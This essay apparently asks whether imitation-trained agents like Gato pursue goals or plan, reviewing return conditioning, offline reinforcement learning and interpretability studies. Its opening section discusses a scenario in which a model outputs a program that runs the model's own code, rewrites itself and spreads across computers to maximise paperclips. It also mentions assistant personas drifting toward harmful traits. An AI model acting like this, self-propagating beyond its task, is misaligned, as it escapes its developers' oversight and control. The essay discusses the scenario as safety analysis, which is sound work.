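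The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program. The program queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns. Every query starts with the same line, which states that the purpose is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow.

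In the story, the developer reads the program and doesn't run it. The essay then considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed. (As printed, it misspells a variable name, so the ideas would never reach the second query.) It might have placed some unwanted orders. Or one of the queries might have produced code to coordinate the others, followed by code that rewrote the original program, spread it to more computers and stored the results in a shared database. The result would be a large population of programs searching for ways to get paperclips, all using a model no smarter than before. The essay describes this system as evolving "around the model" rather than inside it.

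The essay concludes that developers should worry about very effective answers, whether or not the system that produces them is an agent. Some of the most effective answers to practical requests are programs that act on their own, so a system that answers well enough will sometimes produce one. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could still suggest a program that calls another model.

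The weakest step is from prediction to effectiveness. A network that only predicts text gives likely answers, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. The developer of Veedrac's model tuned it to answer well, so it is not a pure predictor. The prompt also describes a smart and helpful language model, and Veedrac explains the program partly as something such an agent would think of. The effectiveness comes from the tuning or from the character in the prompt. Pure imitation would produce it only if the recordings contained similarly effective answers or the network could generalize beyond them.

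A critical commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* thought the essay presented an intuition as an argument. The commenter also read it as claiming that agency is independent of optimization power, and called this clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two. That objection is fair if agency means reliably reaching a target in many different environments, since any system that can do this is almost by definition powerful. But the story depends only on the weaker claim that the part that supplies the intelligence can be separate from the part that keeps pursuing the goal. In the paperclip program, for example, the model supplies the ideas, a few lines of code keep the system pursuing the goal, and a sentence specifies the goal. Replacing "paperclips" with "staples" in that sentence would redirect the whole system.

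A language-model agent has already taken a harmless version of the first step by writing the scripted teachers for Script2Play. The developers wanted these programs and checked their results, so the case is not evidence for the later steps, in which the programs improve and multiply.

When Gato controls a game or a robot arm, it can't take even the first step, because its outputs are joystick commands and arm movements, which can't install a new program. The argument does apply to the loop that runs Gato. If someone moves a block and the arm follows it, the whole loop produces the correction, as in Flint's optimizing systems, and an analysis of the weights alone could miss it.

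### What remains in the weights

One objection is that a prompt can only select a goal that the network can already pursue. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) similarly describes all possible characters as already existing in the language model, with the prompt making it favor the suitable ones. If so, the goal seems to belong to the network, and the prompt only selects it, as a button selects a song on a jukebox.

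Defenders can reply that language models are not limited to a fixed list of goals, because a prompt can describe a character who appears nowhere in the training data and the network will still produce something coherent. The network's abilities then limit what the character can do, but the character's goal comes from the prompt. This reply is weaker for Gato, whose goals come from something much more like a list, since its prompts are normally demonstrations by agents it was trained to imitate, on tasks from its training data.

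The objection also shows that the simulator account explains where the goal is located but not whether the system searches for ways to reach it, so it doesn't settle the dispute about planning. A route finder takes its destination from the user, but the search procedure is part of the program. Gato might similarly take its goal from a demonstration and search for ways to reach it, or it might reproduce the habits of the matching source agent without searching. If it does search, it would be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition while it runs, even though it has no permanent objective.

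### A network that always plays the same agent

The distinction between an actor and its role matters less if the role never changes. If a network behaved like the same ambitious planner under every prompt, people would have to deal with an ambitious planner, whatever they called the network. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this, writing that once role play has real effects, for instance through email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

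Commercial language models have moved in this direction, since developers train them to play one particular character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) updates the simulator account for such systems. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this view, users interact with something like a character in a story that the model generates. The paper leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the model's goal-directed behavior or whether the model has other sources of agency.

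The forum page for *The persona selection model* includes a scenario in which a role becomes permanent. At first the network accepts many descriptions of an author as input. Further training fixes certain inputs, so that it always writes as a helpful chatbot made by a particular company. The goal that a prompt once supplied is then part of the weights, and changing it would take more training.

So far the role does not seem completely fixed. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, a news report, describes work by Christina Lu and colleagues on what they call the assistant axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that shows how closely the model is keeping to its trained character. Less helpful traits can emerge in long or emotionally charged conversations, and the team developed a way to correct this drift. A model that needs correcting is not identical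 to its usual character, though it may be close enough for most purposes.

The lasting character depends on the training data. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short account of the theory, describes human-like behavior as the default for AI assistants, which developers do not have to work to instill. Gato's control data provides no such default, because most of it came from programs trained with rewards. If further training fixed one role in a successor to Gato, that role might be a relentless game player with no human traits.

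Operators can also keep a role constant without changing the weights. Those who run the robot policy π0.7 always set its prompt labels to the highest quality and no mistakes, so in normal use it behaves as if careful work were a standing goal. Someone who sees only normal use can't tell whether that goal depends on the labels. They would have to change the labels to find out, just as locating Gato's goal requires a demonstration that conflicts with what the scene suggests.

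## Whether the agent can outdo its demonstrations

If Gato only copies its source agents, it should match their scores or fall somewhat short of them. If it works toward their goals, it should sometimes find better ways to reach those goals than the source agents did. Researchers can compare the scores, but a higher score alone wouldn't show that Gato has a goal, because a network can beat the agents in its data in several ways that don't require one.

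### Why copies fall short

At run time, a cloned policy's own actions determine what it sees next. In what researchers call compounding error, a mistake can lead the policy into a situation it has learned little about handling, which makes another mistake more likely.

The standard bound on the damage is easy to derive. Suppose that an episode lasts *T* timesteps and that an agent can earn up to one point on each. At timestep *t*, in the situations the source agent would be in, the clone picks a different action with probability ε with index *t*. Until the first such difference, the two agents are in the same position. In the worst case the clone earns nothing from then on, so a first mistake at timestep *t* costs at most *T* − *t* + 1 points. Adding up over all timesteps gives

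$$J_{\text{source}} - J_{\text{clone}} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,T^2,$$

where *J* is the average return and ε without an index is the average mistake rate. The loss can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. A clone that always got back on course immediately would lose only about ε*T*.

Gato's block-stacking episodes last 400 timesteps. Suppose a clone could earn one point per timestep and differed from its source agent once in a thousand actions. It would lose about 0.4 of the 400 points if it always recovered immediately, and about 70 if it never recovered. Real tasks fall in between. Recordings that contain mistakes and recoveries help the network learn to get back on course. Gato's Atari recordings probably contained many of these because they came from agents that were still learning, though the return filter removed the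 lowest-scoring episodes.

Gato scored below its source agents on average in every control domain, which fits this picture. But a goal-seeker with too little capacity would also fall short, so these scores don't rule out that Gato is one.

### Filtering

DeepMind's return filter pushes imitation toward reward before training starts. Suppose that some demonstrators face a single choice. Half the time they take a safe action worth 3 points. The other half they take a gamble that pays 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 point on average. A network that clones them perfectly earns

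$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.0.$$

Now suppose that the developers keep only episodes with a return above 2.4, which is 80% of what a demonstrator who always played safe would earn. All the safe episodes pass, but only one gamble in ten does. The safe action then makes up

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 91\%$$

of the remaining choices, and the clone earns 0.91 × 3 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 2.8. It beats its demonstrators by about 40%, although its loss contains no reward and nothing in the network has to compare the two actions. The filter made the comparison.

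A stricter filter can produce a worse clone, because filtering on returns doesn't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. If the developers keep the best 10% of episodes, half of those are winning gambles and half are safe choices, so the clone earns 2.0 again. If they keep the best 5%, every remaining episode is a winning gamble, and the clone earns 1.0.

Developers could also record the filtered clone acting and apply the 2.4 filter again, which would raise the share of safe choices to about 99%. Repeating this many times would be a simple form of reinforcement learning. Gato's developers filtered the recordings only once, so the filter had a limited effect.

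Filtering the demonstrations helps in practice when skill matters more than luck. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained networks on recordings of agents, from beginners to experts, playing 41 Atari games. Their cloning network scored higher when they trained it on only the best 10% of episodes from each game.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

Imitation can also improve on its sources if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, begin with a proof that plain imitation has a ceiling. Suppose that *k* experts each label the same situations equally often. A perfect imitator then assigns each action the average of the experts' probabilities,

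$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

In this setting, an imitator that samples from the probabilities it learned has an expected reward equal to the average of the experts' expected rewards. Its expected reward therefore can't exceed that of the best expert.

The ceiling disappears if the program samples at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely actions even more likely. Temperature τ changes the learned probabilities to

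$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of twelve worse moves 5% of the time. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the imitator also chooses the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.25, it chooses that move more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the players.

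Low temperature favors common actions, which are better than rare ones only if errors vary more than good decisions do. If the players chose the best move 40% of the time and all made the same blunder the other 60%, a low temperature would make the imitator blunder almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each network learned to predict the text of the games, without access to the board or the players' ratings, and played without search. The researchers rated each network on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

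At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the network with the 1500 limit did not exceed the ratings in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. The recorded moves partly support this. In common positions, players in the stronger datasets chose less varied moves, so there was less disagreement to average out. However, this measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once.

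Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000-limit network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the gain came from a few positions where it was much larger, as one would expect if the network gains mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues state that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that human experts could not.

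The same effect could help an agent like Gato even when all of a task's demonstrations come from one agent. Reinforcement-learning agents often try random actions while they learn. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling can beat a single expert whose errors are random, so an imitator that beat a reinforcement-learning agent might only have left out its random actions.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this work and distinguish averaging from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They made up facts about fictional entities, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature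 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

A model can also rely on different experts for different topics. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that this can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where *r* is an expert's reward on question *x* and *g* is the probability that a recorded answer to *x* came from that expert. In words, each expert has to write more about the topics it knows better. Gato's data meets this condition almost by construction, since the agent that learned Pong appears only in the Pong recordings. Gato therefore outdoes every one of its source agents in breadth, but this is no evidence of a goal. To be informative, a comparison has to pit Gato against its source agent on the same task.

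The remaining way, combining knowledge from different experts, is the most relevant to the dispute. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born. A model that has learned both facts could give the birthplace of the company's founder, although neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that training can produce this ability if combining facts is a simpler solution than memorizing every answer. Their argument resembles the compression argument for goal-seeking. But the model in this experiment combines facts to answer questions, which is further from planning than combining facts about doors and keys to reach an exit.

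### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning lets an imitator learn from poor recordings without copying them indiscriminately. *Just Ask for Generalization*, a blog post by the robotics researcher Eric Jang, describes this as learning all the policies in the data, good and bad, and then asking for the best one. He points out that DeepMind's StarCraft team got better results when its network imitated all players, with each player's skill level given as an input, than when it imitated only experts.

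The Decision Transformer is trained on recorded actions, each labeled with the total reward that the agent went on to collect in that episode. At run time, the operator sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. *RvS* (2021) describes a family of such methods in one framework. They all train a policy on the current state and an outcome that the recorded episode later reached, which can be a goal or an average return.

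A formula in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows what an ideal network of this kind learns. Written with simple probabilities, it is

$$\beta_R(a \mid x) = \frac{P(R \mid x, a)}{P(R \mid x)}\;\beta(a \mid x).$$

Here β(*a* | *x*) is how often the demonstrators took action *a* in situation *x*, and *R* is the target return. The fraction compares how often that action led to the target with how often the demonstrators reached the target overall. The network raises the probability of actions that led to the target more often than average, but an action that no demonstrator took still has a probability of zero.

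In the Decision Transformer, the operator has to choose the target. Lee and colleagues instead trained their network to predict the return as well as the action. At each timestep, the program samples a target return *R* with a log-probability proportional, up to a constant, to

$$\log P_\theta(R \mid \ldots) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \kappa = 10.$$

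The left-hand term keeps the target plausible given the game so far, and the right-hand term favors high returns. The network then produces an action to match the sampled target. This procedure is used only at run time, and training is still ordinary next-token prediction.

The network had 200 million parameters and learned from 4.1 billion unfiltered recorded timesteps. Across the 41 games, it scored 126% of human level, compared with 101% for its dataset (both figures average the middle half of the scores). It beat a cloning network with the same architecture in 31 games. It also did better when trained on all the recordings than on only the best 10%, whereas Lee and colleagues found the opposite for cloning. This suggests that bad examples help when the network can distinguish them from good ones.

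The 126% figure is less impressive because the dataset includes a lot of beginners' play. Networks that specialized in a single game still scored higher. To address the beginners' play, Lee and colleagues also compared their network's three best episodes in each game with the best recorded episode, and found a significant improvement in several games. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the network outdid its data, since there were many more recorded episodes and so more chances for an outstanding one. But the team trained only one copy of the network, and high scores in some games could still come from combining good stretches of different episodes. The program also prompts the network for high returns at every step, so the result is little evidence of what the network would do without that prompting.

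### When success depends on luck

Return conditioning can fail badly in the example of the safe action and the gamble. If the operator asks for a return of 10, the formula gives the gamble a probability of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.05} \times 0.5 = 1.$$

The network always gambles and earns 1.0 on average, half as much as plain cloning. It has learned the recordings perfectly, and in them every demonstrator who earned 10 points had gambled. The mistake is to assume that doing what successful demonstrators did leads to success. A bigger network or more recordings of the same kind would not correct this.

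Asking for a return of 3 would work, since the network would always choose the safe option. But choosing that target requires knowing which returns an agent can achieve reliably, and this is part of what the network was supposed to learn.

Lee and colleagues' sampling rule does not fix the problem. With returns between 0 and 10 and κ = 10, the program would sample a target return of 10 about 99% of the time and score about 1.02 on average. Smaller values of κ would give a mixture of targets, but the average score would still be at most about 2.1, well below the 2.8 from the filter.

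*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling environment, with one safe action and two gambles, to explain why Decision Transformers and related methods fail when outcomes are partly random. It also includes a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it can try to stack four pieces on the right, which works only if the opponent doesn't block. Both strategies can end in a win, so a network that is given only the results of the games learns from lucky players as well as good ones.

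Return conditioning is therefore most reliable when actions largely determine the outcome and the recordings contain the requested return in similar situations. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) studies these conditions, and *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) looks for ways to improve the method. One remedy is to label each action with the average return that follows it instead of the return in that particular episode. In the example, the safe action would then be labeled 3 and the gamble 1, so asking for the highest label would select the safe action. Reinforcement learning often uses estimates of the same averages.

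These failures are also evidence about whether such an agent has a goal. An agent that wanted points and understood the gamble would not take it every time. A return-conditioned network that takes it every time is producing behavior typical of high-scoring episodes rather than trying to score highly.

### Gato's own results

The Atari-only version of Gato beat the average human in most games, but its teachers were reinforcement-learning agents, not average humans. The result shows that the network could reproduce superhuman play found in its training recordings, not that it surpassed its teachers, as people sometimes suggest. Reed and colleagues suggest that more capacity or offline reinforcement learning might close the gap on Atari between the generalist version of Gato and its source agents.

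Gato did outperform a source agent in the robot experiments. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of an agent stacking blocks whose shapes were not in Gato's original training. Ten episodes were enough for Gato to match that agent, both in simulation and on the real robot. With 100 or 1,000 episodes Gato did better than the agent, and with 5,000 it did slightly worse than at its peak.

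In this experiment, the team also conditioned Gato on the normalized return of each episode. Gato could therefore learn during fine-tuning how successful episodes differed from failures, and asking for a high return would make the successful behavior more likely. The source agent was not conditioned on return when it produced the recordings. Return conditioning is therefore enough to explain the improvement, though Gato's earlier training may also have contributed. Reed and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning without the return, which would have separated the two effects.

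Part of Gato's lead on the simulated robot could be chance if the team scored it with their standard procedure for fine-tuning. That procedure was to evaluate the network every 100 training steps, smooth the scores so that each covered 50 episodes, and report the highest one. With a true success rate of 50%, a score from 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the highest of many such scores could easily be 10 points too high.

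### Estimating the value of actions

Filtering and return conditioning both evaluate an action by the outcome of the whole episode it belongs to. Offline reinforcement learning can instead estimate the value of each action, which is the return expected after taking it, and use the estimates for later situations to update those for earlier ones. It can therefore combine parts of different recordings.

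Suppose a delivery robot can leave its dock through a hall or a yard. In the recordings, robots that left through the hall always turned left and earned 1 point, while those that left through the yard earned 2. Other robots started in the hall, turned right and earned 5. Training only on the best episodes from the dock, or asking for the highest return among them, would send the robot through the yard. Offline reinforcement learning can learn that the hall is worth 5 points to a robot that turns right. It then sends the robot from the dock into the hall and to the right, a complete route that no recorded robot took.

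Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, applied this approach to networks about as large as Gato. One part of their system, the critic, estimates the value *Q* of an action. Training moves the policy π toward an improved version,

$$\pi_{\text{imp}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}\;\tilde\pi(a \mid s),$$

where π̃ is a recent version of the policy and η controls how strongly value matters. If the safe action has a value of 3, the gamble has a value of 1, and η is 1, a single such step moves the choice from 50% safe to 88%. A second step would bring it to 98%. Because the policy itself proposes the actions that the critic scores, training can favor an action that no source agent took in that situation. The critic may overestimate such actions, so the team mixed in ordinary cloning to keep the policy close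 to the recordings.

The team trained on 3.64 million episodes from 132 simulated and real control tasks. The results below compare offline reinforcement learning with two kinds of cloning, using networks of about one billion parameters. In "cloning plus critic", the network learned to estimate values but the policy did not use them.

| Simulated task | Success rate in the recordings | Cloning successful episodes only | Cloning plus critic | Offline reinforcement learning |
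|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building towers | 75% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |
| Building pyramids | 75% | 64.0% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Inserting gears | 97% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Stacking two blocks | 28% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% |

On block stacking, where the recordings were poor, offline reinforcement learning succeeded about twice as often as the source policy. Both kinds of cloning did worse than the source, even though one was trained on data with the failures removed. On the other tasks, every method fell short of the recordings. Using reward in training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will outdo its sources, and it helps most when there is a lot to improve.

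The cloning network with an unused critic learned to predict which actions lead to reward, but it still succeeded only 11% of the time. A network can therefore predict reward without choosing actions that increase it. Finding a representation of the score inside Gato would not show that Gato was trying to increase it.

The difference was larger on a real robot arm. Cloning plus critic succeeded in 7.1% of trials, and offline reinforcement learning with settings tuned for each dataset succeeded in 69.8%. Springenberg and colleagues then recorded the robot's own attempts, added them to the data and trained again. After three rounds the success rate was 93.2%. Each round of training was offline, but the whole cycle was trial and error, which was not part of Gato's training.

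Jang argued in his post that offline reinforcement learning made worse use of large datasets than supervised learning did. Lee and colleagues found support for this a year later, when one such method, conservative Q-learning, failed to improve as they enlarged its network. The method of Springenberg and colleagues, however, did improve with size, and its advantage over cloning grew with computing power. On the Control Suite tasks it reached 87.7% of the source agents' level, compared with Gato's 63.6%. Part of that difference comes from a better architecture, since cloning successful episodes with the new network reached 75.8%. The method also needs a reward for each recorded step, which is difficult to supply for many real tasks.

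More recently, the robot policy π0.7 was faster at some tasks than the reward-trained specialists it imitated. But its operators used prompt labels to ask for high speed, and a policy that copied the specialists' faster episodes would also be faster than their average.

### A more decisive test

Researchers would need a source agent with systematic mistakes to distinguish a copy from a system that pursues the goal itself. For the box-pushing game Sokoban, this could be a program that always looks exactly five pushes ahead. It would avoid every trap within that range and miss traps that become visible only after eight pushes. Because these mistakes are not random, sampling from a copy at a low temperature could not average them away.

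The researchers would train a network on all of this program's games, without filtering them by return or including a return or quality label in the input. They would run the network and the program on the same new puzzles. A good copy would fall into the eight-push traps about as often as the program does. If the network avoided them much more often, and solved more puzzles as a result, it would be very hard to explain as a copy. The researchers would also need to test a version of the program that makes random errors at the network's rate, because an inaccurate copy will sometimes avoid a trap by luck.

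The chess, Atari and robot results don't meet these conditions, because each depended on low-temperature sampling or some use of reward. A positive result in the Sokoban test would be strong evidence that imitation can produce an agent that pursues a goal more effectively than its source. A negative result would count against that claim, but the network might still plan. It could have learned to look five pushes ahead, as the program does, in which case it would make the same mistakes because of the same limited lookahead.

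## Whether the network plans or learns toward reward while it runs

Researchers cannot tell from scores whether a network plans, because a network that has only learned to imitate a planner's moves may choose the same move as a planner almost every time. They have to examine the computation inside the network.

Researchers mostly study this by probing and intervention. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something, such as a player's later moves, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, as *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), a paper on robot models, points out. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. They may copy in activations from a different input (activation patching),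 set some to zero (ablation) or add a chosen vector (steering).

Each result below depends on how the network learned. Training on reward may produce planning where imitation would not, so a finding about a reward-trained network may not apply to Gato, which learned by imitation.

### Strong chess without search

The best-known test of how far supervised learning can replace search comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To choose a move in position *s*, a short program asks the network for the value *Q* of every legal move and plays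 the best one:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q_\theta(s, a).$$

Neither the program nor the network's input includes any later position. The largest network nevertheless reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score. Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates it was trained on.

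This player has an advantage over Gato because engineers programmed it to compare candidate moves by score, which is a search one move deep. The team's behavioral-cloning network is more like Gato, since it learned only to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Among networks with 9 million parameters, the cloning network solved 65.7% of puzzles and the value-predicting network solved 83.3%. Much of this gap probably comes from the amount of data, since the value network learned from all of the legal moves in each position, about 30 of them. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported that explanation.

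The cloning result is still impressive for a small network that outputs a move in a single pass. It means imitating a search program can produce good moves in unfamiliar tactical positions. It doesn't show whether the network searches, because a rich set of heuristics might produce equally good moves. The depth experiments are also ambiguous, because a search needs many steps in a row but a chain of heuristics might too. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles and networks with 4 layers solved 40.5%, and the gains leveled off at about 16 layers.

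When the network was winning easily, it also sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and failed to finish the game. The training labels are enough to explain this, so it need not mean that the network couldn't plan. Ruoss and colleagues gave every move that led to a forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so even a perfect planner that cared only about those values would have had no reason to prefer mate in three to mate in five.

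### Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of a different chess player, Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but the paper studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that picks a move from a board position in one pass.

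According to the paper's appendix, this Leela network learned by supervised learning from the searches of an earlier model. Leela is usually described as a reinforcement-learning system, which is accurate for the project as a whole. For each position, the search visits promising moves more often, and training pushes the network's probability for each move toward that move's share of the visits. The network therefore imitates an agent that plans. This makes it much better evidence about Gato than the reinforcement-learning label suggests, although Gato's source agents were mostly networks without a tree search.

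The team selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is Leela's second, after the opponent's reply. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could look for the third move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

Replacing the activations for that square with those from a slightly altered board made Leela much less likely to find the correct first move. In layer 10, the log odds of that move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to

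$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%.$$

The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged only 0.55. Attention heads move information between squares, and the team also found one that often moves it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

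Together these experiments are strong evidence that Leela's choice of move depends on a representation of a later move. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which a search would have to do.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces in Leela of the player's moves as far as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy there was low. On 609 puzzles with alternative lines, Cruz disrupted the squares belonging to one line, and the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one option. However, the mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. Leela seems to have several specialized ways of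 looking ahead rather than one general search procedure.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead remained, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from safety recovered the correct move in 71.7% of them.

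Leela's network has another output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave a better estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. The network can therefore represent a useful objective and look ahead without choosing the move that scores best on that objective. The network also departs from its training target in these cases, since Sandmann and colleagues report that the search would have put almost all its weight on the solution. They attribute the error to a tendency toward safe play, which is usually sensible but overrides look-ahead in unusual positions. Leela's network remains a borderline case under the strict definition, which requires a search that ranks candidates by an explicit objective.

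### Agents that learned from reward

The clearest example of planning is in a network trained by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies DRC, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. "Model-free" means its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for planning with one.

Researchers used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, followed how plans formed in the agent's activations, and changed those plans to check that its behavior changed too. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent became able to play better with extra computing time. Its method resembles a search that extends a route from both ends at once and explores several possibilities in parallel.

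This is limited evidence about Gato, because DRC learned from reward and its recurrent network can apply the same layers repeatedly before it acts, whereas Gato's layers run once per token. Gato did learn Sokoban from an agent trained with reward, and Reed and colleagues say that succeeding at the game requires planning ahead. But nobody has established that their source agent planned as DRC does, or that Gato had to reproduce any such planning to achieve its score.

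Training on reward doesn't guarantee planning either. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes a transformer with about 5 million parameters trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps to play Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The project used linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, to look for the agent's current goal. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. In Craftax, the player's surroundings and inventory often make the next useful action obvious, so the probes might have detected the situation rather than a goal. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not change what it pursued.

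Changing the weights worked better. The project trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new objective. The post interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general planning mechanism that could be redirected to any goal. This interpretation fits the evidence, but the failure of the probes supports it less than it may seem to.

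A failed search for goals in the Craftax agent can't prove that it has none, because another method might find them. It does count against goals stored in a simple linear form. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) tried to change the rhymes that Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, was planning to write. Six standard methods, including probes, steering and activation patching, never produced the intended rhyme, although the same style of steering changed a factual answer from Paris to Berlin with a probability of 39.3%. A different method, which decomposes the network's activity into many sparse features, did find a planning circuit.

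### Gato's attention maps

The published evidence about Gato's internals is much more limited. Reed and colleagues visualized its attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each earlier token. For each image patch, they averaged the attention it received from later tokens in the same timestep. In block stacking and in games such as Breakout and Pong, some attention heads followed the objects and areas relevant to the task.

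These attention maps are good evidence that Gato distinguishes relevant parts of an image from the background. They provide almost no evidence about planning, because a Pong player has to find the ball whether it plans or relies on habit. The maps also come from the first of Gato's 24 layers, where very little computation has taken place, and the team picked the attention heads by hand. Nor does an attention map establish that the highlighted area affects the action. To test that, researchers would have to change the area's activations and see whether Gato acted differently.

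The team also examined layer 12, halfway through the network. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, averaged the activations over 128 tokens, and projected the results into two dimensions. Episodes clustered by task, and related tasks lay close together. Even a task that was absent from Gato's training appeared near others from its domain. This agrees with the devil's advocate's guess that Gato first identifies the domain, but it doesn't test whether the later layers then process each domain separately.

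The clusters are not evidence of goals either, for the same reason the Craftax probes were not. Boxing and block stacking look so different that even the raw input would separate them. Comparing the drawer and block tasks would be a better test, because both have the same scene.

### Robot policies and language models trained on recordings

More recent robot policies trained by imitation are easier to study internally, since several are openly available. This research is still at an early stage, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) counts only a handful of studies that examine the internals of such models.

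In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one with the drawer and the block. They recorded the activations of π0.5, a robot policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, while it carried out one task, then inserted those activations while it was running on a different scene with a different instruction. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other robot models, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

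In tests with a real robot arm, the team also moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the old position. It picked up another block if one was there, and otherwise closed on nothing. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, not a concept of the task that the model could apply to the current scene.

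That conclusion is stronger than this experiment supports. In the test with different scenes, the team overwrote two late layers in the part of the model that generates movements, at every timestep. Even a model that plans might have computed where to move before those layers, leaving them to represent only the movement itself. Overwriting them would then make it repeat an old path, just as π0.5 did. The result is good evidence about what these layers contain, but planning could still take place earlier.

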